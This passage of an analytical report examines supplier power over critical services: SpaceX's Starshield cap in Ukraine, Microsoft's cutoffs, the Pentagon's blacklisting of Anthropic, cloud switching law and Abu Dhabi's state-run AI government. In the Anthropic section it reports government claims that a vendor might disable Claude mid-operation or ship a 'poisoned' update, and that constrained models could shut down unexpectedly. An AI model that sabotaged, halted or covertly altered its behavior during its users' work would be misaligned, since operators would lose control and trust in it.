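The people who could have ordered the cap publicly blamed each other or nobody. Musk wrote on October 15 that the US government owns and controls Starshield systems, and that the military and ultimately the president decide any limits. Two days later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that nobody at the White House had ordered a slowdown and that it "sort of happened" (Mollman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*). Trump said it wasn't him and he didn't think it was Musk. According to the senators' letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested that SpaceX could impose restrictions under its own terms of service, and Rubio later said that decisions about Starlink access were up to the company.

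On October 24, hours after Zelensky announced the restoration, Musk wrote that Ukraine's military had violated Starlink's terms by using it for "offensive drone strikes to kill people" and said "that loophole was closed last week." The Associated Press article *Elon Musk says he cut back Starlink access in Ukraine* (2026) treats this as an admission that SpaceX had throttled the service. But Musk still maintained that the government controlled any changes to Starshield.

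Unnamed sources gave two accounts of who ordered the slowdown. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, and that Pentagon leaders received a message that Ukraine's Starshield service needed to be slowed. The three officials didn't say who had made the decision. CNN later reported that SpaceX executives and defense officials had privately told some lawmakers the same thing, though the executives had an obvious interest in that account. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* instead attributes the decision to Musk, citing people familiar with the matter, and The Wall Street Journal also reported that he had ordered the restrictions.

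Musk's post of October 24 does not fully answer Ukraine's complaint, because the post is about Starlink and the complaint was about Starshield. Beskrestnov replied that ordinary Starlink works only up to 70–90 kilometers per hour, too slow for the strikes that Musk described. SpaceX may have begun applying the civilian rules to Ukraine's Starshield terminals, since both services use the same satellites. A Ukrainian military source quoted by Meduza put the limit for ordinary terminals on drones at 160 kilometers per hour, the same as the October cap, but Beskrestnov's lower figure counts against this explanation.

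SpaceX had objected to offensive use of Starlink since at least February 2023, when its president said the company had taken steps to prevent it. Yet by 2025 some Ukrainian attack drones carried Starlink antennas. A supplier that enforces a rule only some of the time can still cite it as justification whenever it decides to act.

The two anonymous accounts could both be true. Someone in the White House may have asked for a slowdown, and Musk may have decided to go along with it. Dysa's sources said earlier administrations had asked SpaceX several times to turn Starlink on or off in various countries.

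If the White House ordered the cap, the case comes close to the joint threat that Clayton and colleagues model, because one government could withdraw several services over a single demand. US officials had also threatened to stop sharing intelligence with Ukraine and to suspend European purchases of American weapons for it unless Ukraine ended its long-range strikes on Russian energy sites. If Musk acted alone, a private supplier changed how an army could fight, under a contract that the US government was paying for. Three House members argued in a letter that either possibility would be alarming (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

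### What Congress has done

That letter, dated October 23, asked the White House who had authorized the cap, how they had carried it out and whether it broke the contract. The three members wanted a briefing within 14 days. Nine senators, four of them Republicans, had already asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. By November 12, 105 lawmakers had demanded an explanation and the return of full service, according to UNN's *Конгресс США требует от администрации Трампа и SpaceX объяснений из-за ограничений Starshield*.

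The next day, Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons told Musk to preserve the contracts, network logs, configuration changes and messages about Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine, and to answer their questions by November 30. The logs could matter most because they should show when someone changed the settings and from which account, even if every official keeps denying responsibility.

Himes went further on November 20, writing that SpaceX had given no substantive response to repeated requests for a briefing, and that until it did, he would find it difficult to keep supporting funding for government-owned systems developed by SpaceX. *Trump intel chief warned no funding for Musk's SpaceX without answers* (Cohen, Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reported a similar warning to the administration. Himes is due to become chairman of the committee in January, which would give him more power to act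 on his warning.

One way to do so is "ring fencing," in which Congress uses the annual law that authorizes intelligence spending to block money for a project until certain conditions are met. Congress had not restricted any funds by late November, and it was unclear whether Himes had the votes. The threatened funding is for government-owned systems that might give Washington more direct control than a commercial service does, so withholding it could prolong the dependence that Himes objects to. US forces also rely on SpaceX for launches and communications, so a wider funding cut would hurt the government too.

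Republicans were still asking questions in early December. Representative Brian Fitzpatrick wanted Congress to question Musk and Hegseth together, and Representative Mike Turner said that nobody but the president should have such a switch. Representative Michael McCaul said, "We don't know what the real answer is there" (Mollman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s influence over military operations faces renewed Republican scrutiny*).

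### The four tests

Ukrainian crews worked out the speed limit within hours by watching when their drones lost contact, but they couldn't see who had changed the setting. In late November Zelensky said that SpaceX was responsible on the technical side but that he didn't know who had made the political decision, according to h.ua's *Зеленський про роботу Starshield і обмеження* (2026).

Ukraine didn't approve the October cap, and there is no sign that Congress did. If the order came from the White House, at least an elected government was involved, which American voters and lawmakers can hold to account. Ukrainians have no such power over whoever gave the order.

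Ukraine could refuse Washington's demands, but it had no alternative to Starshield for flying its fast drones. Ordinary Starlink terminals kept working, and the army could still communicate. On October 15, Zelensky vowed further strikes on Russian oil, according to a Forbes headline that the senators cite, so the cap hadn't produced a public concession by then.

Someone lifted the cap after about ten days, but no court or legislature had ordered its removal. Trump had said the day before that he would "get it straightened out" if problems persisted, and the outcry in Congress may have helped. Ukraine reported new restrictions less than three weeks later, which suggests that the reversal depended on the goodwill of whoever controlled the setting.

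### What Ukraine could switch to

European allies had no ready-made alternative to offer Ukraine in October, according to The Straits Times' *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (2026). The closest European alternative, OneWeb, had about 650 satellites in 2025, against more than 7,900 for SpaceX. An AI-generated summary of the Straits Times article adds that experts consider OneWeb unsuited to frontline use, that Ukraine would need new terminals for it, and that the European Union's planned network, IRIS², is years away.

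The terminals are a fairly small part of the problem. Poland spent $89 million on about 25,000 of them, or roughly $3,600 each, including the subscriptions it had paid by then. Replacing all 50,000 at that price would cost about $180 million, which Ukraine's allies could afford. Building and launching a rival set of satellites would take far longer, which is why Ukraine would lose so much in a cutoff. In October, it lost one use of the network for about ten days. A complete cutoff would also take away the army's other uses, perhaps for years.

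Some partial substitutes may come sooner. Ukraine has been finding workarounds (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*). *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) describes another possibility, a Canadian network backed by a C$2.3 billion contract. European governments have also begun to look for suppliers that Musk doesn't control (Novelly and Demarest, 2026, *Ukraine's Starlink woes spur Europe to look for non-Musk alternatives*).

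Poland already pays more to use a mix of military and commercial satellite systems, so that it can fall back on one if another fails. A second network could help Ukraine even if it were slower or covered less of the front, because it would keep some units connected during a cutoff and so make the threat of one less effective. But it would need to be entirely independent of SpaceX, including for launches. In Washington, Turner expects a vigorous debate next year about whether the Pentagon should have its own satellite system, but he has not offered a bill or a timetable.

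## Microsoft, Anthropic and the power to withdraw a service

Nobody has established who ordered the October slowdown of Starshield, but the record is clearer in three other disputes. In 2025 the prosecutor of an international court lost his Microsoft email after the US government imposed sanctions on him. The same year, Microsoft itself stopped supplying some services to an Israeli military unit. In 2026 the US Defense Department expelled the AI company Anthropic from its systems because Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how its models could be used.

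### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. In November 2024 its judges issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. President Trump responded in February 2025 with an executive order that allowed sanctions on court officials, and his administration first sanctioned the prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies generally need a license to supply services to someone on the sanctions list.

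That May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection.

Both accounts can be true, since the court could keep its Microsoft services while Khan lost his account. But it is unclear from Microsoft's wording whether its own staff disconnected Khan or the court did so to protect everyone else's service. If the court disconnected him, the threat of sanctions was enough to cut him off without Microsoft having to withdraw anything.

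In October 2025, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a set of open-source programs put together by a German government-owned company. The court can run open-source code on its own servers, and no supplier can revoke it.

New office software won't protect the court's staff from the other effects of sanctions. Washington sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, in August 2025. He told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that a travel site had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. Sanctions make many suppliers drop the same person at once, much like the joint threat Clayton and colleagues describe, here aimed at an individual.

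### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025, the Guardian and its partners +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's military eavesdropping agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud in Europe. They said the system collected calls from a whole population rather than from selected suspects. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

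Microsoft opened a review. On September 25, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so the company disabled some of the unit's subscriptions. It kept supplying other services to Israel, including cybersecurity.

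Microsoft had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its technology that spring and found no evidence that anyone had used it to harm people in Gaza. Even in September, it relied on its own business records and said it had not examined the customer's content. A cloud company that promises its customers privacy can't easily tell when they break its terms, and in this case journalists and their sources did most of the inspecting.

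Microsoft's withdrawal ended its own part in the surveillance, but there is no public evidence that the surveillance stopped. The Guardian reported that the unit had kept as much as 8,000 terabytes of recordings in the Dutch data center, seemed to have moved them out within days of the August story, and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

### Anthropic's two limits

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The contract terms for the Defense Department prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

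The department wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include a clause granting this right in every AI contract. On February 24, he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree.

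Hegseth backed the deadline with two threats that are hard to reconcile. One was to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for products that could let someone sabotage military systems. The other was to use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Defense Department up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sews army uniforms from using Claude to answer customer emails. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

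The official case for the designation rested on a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. The California court found no evidence for this. Once the department has installed a copy of Claude, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers test it first. Anthropic couldn't detect a breach of its two limits, which existed only in the contract. SpaceX, by contrast, can change Starshield's service while a drone is in the air.

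During the lawsuit, the government moved away from the claim about a remote switch and argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update. It also relied on its distrust of the company. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, and Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the department before the designation that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

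### Two courts, two laws

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing the government and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

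Lin drew some of her evidence from the government's own conduct. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That spring, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. Lin thought neither the email nor the discussions were consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

On September 25, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The difference comes partly from the wording of the laws:

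| | Law in the California case | Law in the Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| What they might do, besides sabotage | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in Washington that "manipulate" doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves, and the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law, but it disagreed with her about retaliation, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on regulating AI.

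Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage," and so covers only deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar point in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), calling the law a potentially coercive tool for federal purchasing.

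The Defense Department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while the wider bans remain blocked. Neither outcome is final. The government was expected to appeal Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

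On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days, by September 1. On September 11 officials still expected moving classified work off Claude to take until October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The BBC reported on October 5 that the department had stopped using Claude, about five weeks late. Claude's use in many systems, including one that Palantir runs for sorting and analyzing intelligence, slowed the removal, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

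The department needed seven months to replace an AI model, even though it is one of the richest customers in the world, competitors were eager to sell it another, and the old model still worked in the meantime. One of those competitors was SpaceX's xAI, so the department escaped one supplier's conditions but gave more business to an owner it already relied on.

### Who held the veto

The US government had the power to block Khan's email service through sanctions. Microsoft could have challenged the sanctions in court, but it couldn't lawfully ignore them, and the court in The Hague had no say in American law. Microsoft itself made the decision about Unit 8200, under its own terms of service. Its employees and the press could put pressure on it, but the Palestinians whose calls were in the recordings had no right to demand that it act, or even to find out whether it had.

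In the Anthropic dispute, Anthropic could refuse to sign the contract, and the department could refuse to buy. The government's position was much stronger because, unlike an ordinary buyer, it could also try to take away Anthropic's other customers. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

A supplier's refusal can protect people outside the contract. If the law doesn't yet cover what AI makes possible, a company that won't sell a tool for mass surveillance may be the only obstacle, at least until a competitor sells it. But nobody elected Amodei or Smith, and the people they protect can't hold them to their promises. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers, and it could drop the last two limits at any time. Suppliers can also refuse or restrict service for worse reasons. Musk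 cited Starlink's terms of service after the restrictions in Ukraine.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* calls this kind of power private governance and describes it as most dangerous when a service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. Anthropic's limits applied to an important service, and for about seven months the company was hard to replace. But the limits were in a contract that the customer could read and reject, so they are less worrying than a setting that someone changes without notice.

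The government's best reply is that elected officials, acting within the law, should decide how the military fights. If every supplier added its own limits, commanders would have to check which contract covered each tool, and a company would decide what vague terms such as "mass surveillance" mean. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in a meeting the department would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" at a hearing in May.

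The appeals court also reasoned that even if Anthropic can't alter an installed copy of Claude, it trains every new version, and the department can't use an old one forever. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the possibility that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly during an operation.

These are good reasons to buy from someone else, but they don't justify forbidding a uniform maker to use Claude. Lin agreed that the department was free to switch suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help with the handover. Anthropic's lawyer said much the same in Washington, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). "All lawful uses" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds if the officials who want to use the tool also decide, often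 in secret, what the law allows. Congress could write the two limits into law or reject them, so that they would no longer depend on who runs Anthropic.

### Why leaving a cloud takes so long

Synergy Research Group, which tracks spending on rented computing, put Amazon's share of the world market at 29% in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. These shares usually change by only a point or two a year. In Europe, American companies had about 70% of the market and European ones about 15%. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that fewer than 1% of British cloud customers switch provider in a year.

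Moving the data is often the easiest part. Sending 8,000 terabytes, the amount the Guardian described in the Netherlands, takes a little over seven days at 100 gigabits per second, or about 74 days at 10 gigabits per second. At an illustrative price of five cents a gigabyte, it would cost $400,000, which a government can easily afford. A working benefits system is much harder to move than archived recordings, which are just files.

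Programs call the cloud provider's own services, such as databases, message queues and AI models, through interfaces that differ between providers. A customer that used Amazon's own database service can't simply copy its program to Google. Engineers have to rewrite the parts that store and look up records, then test whether the new version gives the same answers. Programs built on open-source databases and standard packaging move more easily, but customers often choose the provider's own version because it takes less work to run.

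Access systems cause another delay. Each cloud has its own way of recording which employee or program may open which file, and a large organization may have many thousands of these rules. A mistake in translating them can lock staff out or expose confidential records. This work usually has to come early because nobody can safely use the new system without it. Staff must also learn the new provider's tools while they keep the old system running, and the customer pays for both systems during that time.

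### European and British rules on switching

Since September 12, 2025, the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch providers. A contract may require no more than two months' notice, and the provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move. If the provider shows that this is technically impossible, it can take up to seven months. The customer must also have at least 30 days after the move to retrieve its data.

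Until January 12, 2027, providers may charge customers for switching, but only what it costs them. After that date they may not charge for switching at all, including for transferring the data out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had already dropped transfer fees for departing customers in 2024, so the ban may change less than one would expect.

The act also sets requirements for interfaces, which vary by service. A provider that rents out basic computing and storage must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results elsewhere. Providers of more complete services must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format. Neither kind of provider has to rebuild the customer's software for a competitor's cloud. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed lighter rules for many older contracts, especially those for customized services.

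These rules help a customer who decides to leave while the supplier keeps the service running. They offer little to someone in Khan's position, because nine months of notice and transition don't help if US law requires the supplier to stop immediately.

The Commission's planned Cloud and AI Development Act is supposed to go further by expanding Europe's data center capacity and setting common criteria for the cloud services that public bodies buy. The Commission intended to propose it by early 2026 but then postponed it. Parliament and the member states must approve any such law. They took almost two years to approve the Data Act, and its main rules applied only 20 months after it entered into force.

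In Britain, an inquiry group at the competition authority concluded in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the cloud market and that competition wasn't working well. It objected to transfer fees, technical barriers and Microsoft's higher prices for some of its software when customers run it on competitors' clouds. It recommended that the authority investigate whether both companies have "strategic market status." The authority could set binding rules for a company with that status, but the recommendation alone doesn't require either company to change anything.

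### Sovereign clouds

A "sovereign cloud" is meant to keep a country's data and services under that country's control, but suppliers use the name for different arrangements. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, has separate data centers, European staff and European subsidiaries, but Amazon owns it. Bleu, in France, belongs to the French companies Orange and Capgemini and runs Microsoft's software.

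Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require an American company to hand over data it controls, wherever it is stored, including on servers in Europe. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that he couldn't guarantee French data would never go to US authorities without France's consent. If the customer alone holds the encryption keys, the supplier may have nothing readable to hand over, but many cloud services have to decrypt data to process it.

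Local ownership removes more of the problem, because Microsoft can't simply switch off servers that Bleu owns and operates. But Bleu still needs updates from Microsoft, and a future sanctions order could forbid Microsoft from sending them. Without updates, the cloud software would keep working at first but become dangerous as attackers discovered its flaws. In the Anthropic case, too, the company couldn't disable an installed model but did control the next version.

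That delay leaves the control point in place but can reduce the damage its holder can do. Suppose a ministry would lose $1 million a day without its cloud and needs 300 days to replace it. If the supplier can switch the service off at once, the ministry loses $300 million. If a local operator can keep the old software running safely for 120 days while the ministry builds the replacement, the ministry goes without a cloud for only 180 days and loses $180 million.

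In April 2025, Microsoft promised to fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if necessary. The copies could extend those 120 days considerably, provided the partners had engineers who knew the code well enough to repair it without Microsoft's help.

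## Abu Dhabi: a state that owns most of the layers

Abu Dhabi is moving its whole government onto a sovereign cloud that, like Bleu in France, uses Microsoft's technology. But the company that operates the cloud belongs to a group that the ruler's brother controls. The government also owns the electricity supply and runs the app people use to deal with the state. The ruling family holds these layers through state funds, company boards and public offices, while Musk holds a similar set through voting shares.

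Abu Dhabi is the largest of the seven emirates that make up the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, is also the country's president. About 4.1 million people live there, most of them foreigners.

### An "AI-native" government by 2027

The Department of Government Enablement's *Abu Dhabi to be the world's first fully AI-native government* commits AED13 billion (about $3.5 billion) to this goal from 2025 to 2027. By the end of that period, the department wants to automate every government process, move all government computing to the sovereign cloud and use more than 200 AI tools. "AI-native" seems to mean that AI will handle routine work in every department, whereas most governments have added a chatbot to a few services.

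Residents mostly encounter the plan through an app called TAMM. It combines services from more than 30 public bodies, including the police, hospitals and transport agencies, according to Apolitical. A feature called AutoGov, which the Department of Government Enablement launched in 2025, renews licenses and pays recurring charges without waiting for a request. In December 2026 the government added GovIQ, which searches a user's government records for benefits and can complete the application if the user consents (Al Amir 2026, *Abu Dhabi unveils AI assistant that anticipates residents’ needs*).

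People sign in with UAE Pass, the federal government's digital identity. They register on a phone with their national identity card and a face scan. They can then use it to access government services, sign documents electronically and, at many banks, open an account.

In November 2026 Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI on government services, energy, investment and education. Their uses range from permits to the investments of Mubadala, a state fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). One project, "machine-readable government," rewrites regulations so that an AI model can check applications against them. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) reports that the pilot covers food imports.

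By December more than 100 uses of AI were running in over 40 public bodies, and about 200 more were on the way (Pereira 2026, in *AI-native state*). If officials count these the same way as the tools in the strategy, they had reached about half the target with a year left.

### G42, the campus and the power supply

The company G42 does much of this work through its subsidiaries. Core42 runs the sovereign cloud with Microsoft, and Khazna builds data centers. Mubadala and Microsoft both own shares in G42, but Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother, controls it. This makes it hard to say whether G42 is a private company or part of the state. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls G42 the UAE's "national AI champion."

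That announcement, made during President Trump's visit in May 2025, concerned a data center campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 5 gigawatts on 26 square kilometers. G42 leads the campus with American partners. The first gigawatt, a $30 billion project called Stargate UAE, involves OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that in early December 2026 Khazna finished the first two buildings, which have a combined capacity of 200 megawatts (4% of the planned total), and began commissioning them.

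Iranian attacks damaged two of Amazon's data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and Iran later named Stargate UAE as a possible target. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that officials now expect to spread the remaining data centers around the country and may put the most sensitive ones inside mountains. G42 replied that work was going as planned.

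At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). The state would more or less be supplying itself, because state companies own the grid, buy the power from the plants and run the four nuclear reactors at Barakah, which can produce 5.6 gigawatts. The state oil company, ADNOC, supplies gas. The energy regulator is a department of the same government.

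Driverless taxis are an exception, because the government licenses the cars but doesn't own the software that drives them. Since late 2025, people in parts of Abu Dhabi have been able to pay for a ride with nobody at the wheel. The driving systems come from WeRide and Baidu, two Chinese companies that work with Uber and local partners.

| Layer | Main organizations | Who controls them | Status in late 2026 |
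|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | UAE Pass | Federal government | In use |
| Public services | TAMM | Abu Dhabi government | About 1,200 services |
| Cloud | Core42, with Microsoft | G42 and a US company | In use, with government systems still moving |
| AI data centers | Khazna | G42 | First 200 megawatts at the campus in commissioning |
| Telephone and internet networks | e& | A federal state fund, with 60% | In use |
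| Electricity | TAQA, EWEC and ENEC | Abu Dhabi government | In use |
| AI models | OpenAI; the state's own Falcon models | A US company; Abu Dhabi government | In use |
| Driverless taxis | WeRide, Baidu | Chinese companies, under local permits | Carrying paying passengers |

### Sheikh Tahnoon's offices

Tahnoon has been the UAE's national security adviser since 2016 and a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi since 2023. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026) describes his influence as also extending to sovereign wealth, AI investment and relations with Washington. He chairs G42, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (the emirate's largest fund) and First Abu Dhabi Bank (the country's largest bank). Since 2024 he has also chaired the council that sets the emirate's AI policy.

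Tahnoon has a hand in deciding what the security services want from AI, whether the state should build it, and how it is financed and sold. In a system with more separation, different people would make these decisions. If, as security adviser, he wanted G42 to do something that was bad for its business or its users, he would also be the one deciding whether G42 should do it.

The people around him also hold overlapping posts. Al Bayan (2026) carried the state news agency's account of an October board meeting at MGX, an AI investment company that Tahnoon also chairs. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, both attended. Both men also joined the AI council when Abu Dhabi set it up. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, so Abu Dhabi has a financial interest in several companies in the other cases, though its stakes don't let it run them.

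Tahnoon doesn't control everything, but the checks on his power all operate within his own family. The crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, chairs the emirate's Executive Council, which oversees the departments behind TAMM. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) shows him in the leading role for those agreements. In January 2026, Abu Dhabi also moved ADQ, which Tahnoon chaired and which held most of the emirate's electricity business, into a new fund under Khaled. The president can dismiss either man, whereas SpaceX's outside shareholders cannot dismiss Musk.

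### A shipment of coffee beans

At a technology fair in December 2026, an Abu Dhabi official used imported coffee beans to explain the machine-readable government. He said that clearing them used to take days and now takes minutes. Suppose the importer is a foreign resident who owns a café.

The café owner signs in with UAE Pass, a federal system that confirms her identity. The food authority needs her trade license and perhaps her inspection history, which other public bodies hold on the government's cloud. An AI model compares the shipment's papers with the import rules. According to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026), the model returns a decision linked to the exact clauses. An official makes the final decision. She then pays the fee in the app, possibly from an account at First Abu Dhabi Bank, which Tahnoon chairs.

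State-controlled bodies handle every step, although OpenAI and Microsoft supply some of the technology. When everything works, this is better than carrying papers from office to office.

If the application is refused and the notice cites a clause, the applicant at least knows what to argue about, which many applicants elsewhere don't. She can complain first to the food authority and then ask an Abu Dhabi court to annul the decision, usually within 60 days. The ruler appoints the judges, and many are foreigners on renewable contracts. Gabriela Knaul, then the UN's special rapporteur on judicial independence, criticized such contracts in 2015 because they leave judges insecure in their jobs. A judge could still be fair in a case about coffee, but there is more reason to worry if the refusal began with the security services.

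A problem at an earlier step is harder to fix. The food authority can't correct a faulty identity record, because a federal agency holds it. If the fault locks her out of UAE Pass, she also loses the usual way to file a complaint online. She would need a staffed office, and someone there with the authority to consider more than what the computer shows.

The official's final say matters only if he has time to use it. If he must review 200 applications in an eight-hour day, he has less than two and a half minutes for each. He will probably accept most of the model's recommendations, and may have to justify himself only when he rejects one.

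### What residents can see and change

Outsiders can't inspect much of this system. The federal data protection law of 2021 lets people see and correct the data companies hold about them, but it exempts government data and the public bodies that process it. The café owner therefore has more duties over her customers' loyalty card data than the food authority has over its file on her. Health and banking data fall under separate laws. The Department of Government Enablement says TAMM analyzes users' behavior and preferences to tailor its services.

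Abu Dhabi has some internal oversight. Every public body now has a chief data and AI officer, but the Department of Government Enablement makes these officers responsible for spreading AI as well as governing it. Because their success depends on adoption, they aren't well placed to stop a bad project.

Journalists are unlikely to fill the gap the way the Guardian and its partners did with Unit 8200. Another 2021 law makes it a crime to damage the state's reputation online. Much of what outsiders know about TAMM comes from the government or from newspapers such as The National, which belongs to a media company owned by another of the president's brothers. Their figures may well be right, but outsiders have little chance to check them independently.

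No elected body approved the plan. The UAE's only national assembly, the Federal National Council, has 40 members. The emirates' rulers appoint half of them and select the voters who elect the other half. Foreign residents can't vote. Abu Dhabi has eight seats, four of them elected. The council debates federal bills and can suggest changes, but the president can enact a law over its objections. The council has no vote on Abu Dhabi's own digital strategy or budget.

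Residents have a little more room to refuse. GovIQ is supposed to act only with consent, and service centers still exist. A resident who dislikes the app could presumably go to one instead, though it would use the same records and probably the same models. Foreigners can leave the country, but that usually means giving up a job and a home. It is hard to tell how often such identity checks wrongly deny people benefits in Abu Dhabi, though the evidence from India is much better.

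Apart from the courts, only the officials who made a decision and the family above them can reverse it. TAMM gives residents one small power of this kind. If someone reports a broken streetlight, the department can't close the case until that person confirms the repair (Stanciuc (2026), in *Abu Dhabi’s AI-native government runs daily life*). Applying the same rule to complaints about refusals would be a real change.

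### The government's case

Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform makes dealing with the government easier. The Department of Government Enablement (2026) reports that it settles 90% of requests within a day, works in more than 90 languages and satisfies 92.5% of its users. The range of languages must be very useful in a place with so many migrants who can't read Arabic. A service like this might have helped the disability claimants who couldn't get past Social Security's phone system. Essaid (2026) reports in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* that the OpenAI agreements should bring further gains.

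The department also claims that TAMM eliminates 36 million visits a year. That is almost nine per resident, so the department probably counts each online transaction as a visit that someone would otherwise have made.

The economic argument is that Abu Dhabi can't rely on oil revenue forever. Peng Xiao of G42 wants the UAE to export intelligence instead of energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). The digital strategy is supposed to add AED24 billion to the emirate's economy by 2027 and create 5,000 jobs. Abu Dhabi has also begun to offer its government services system to other governments (The National, 2026, *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Global to export AI-powered government services worldwide*). A government that accepted would get a working product but might come to depend on Abu Dhabi for its own public services.

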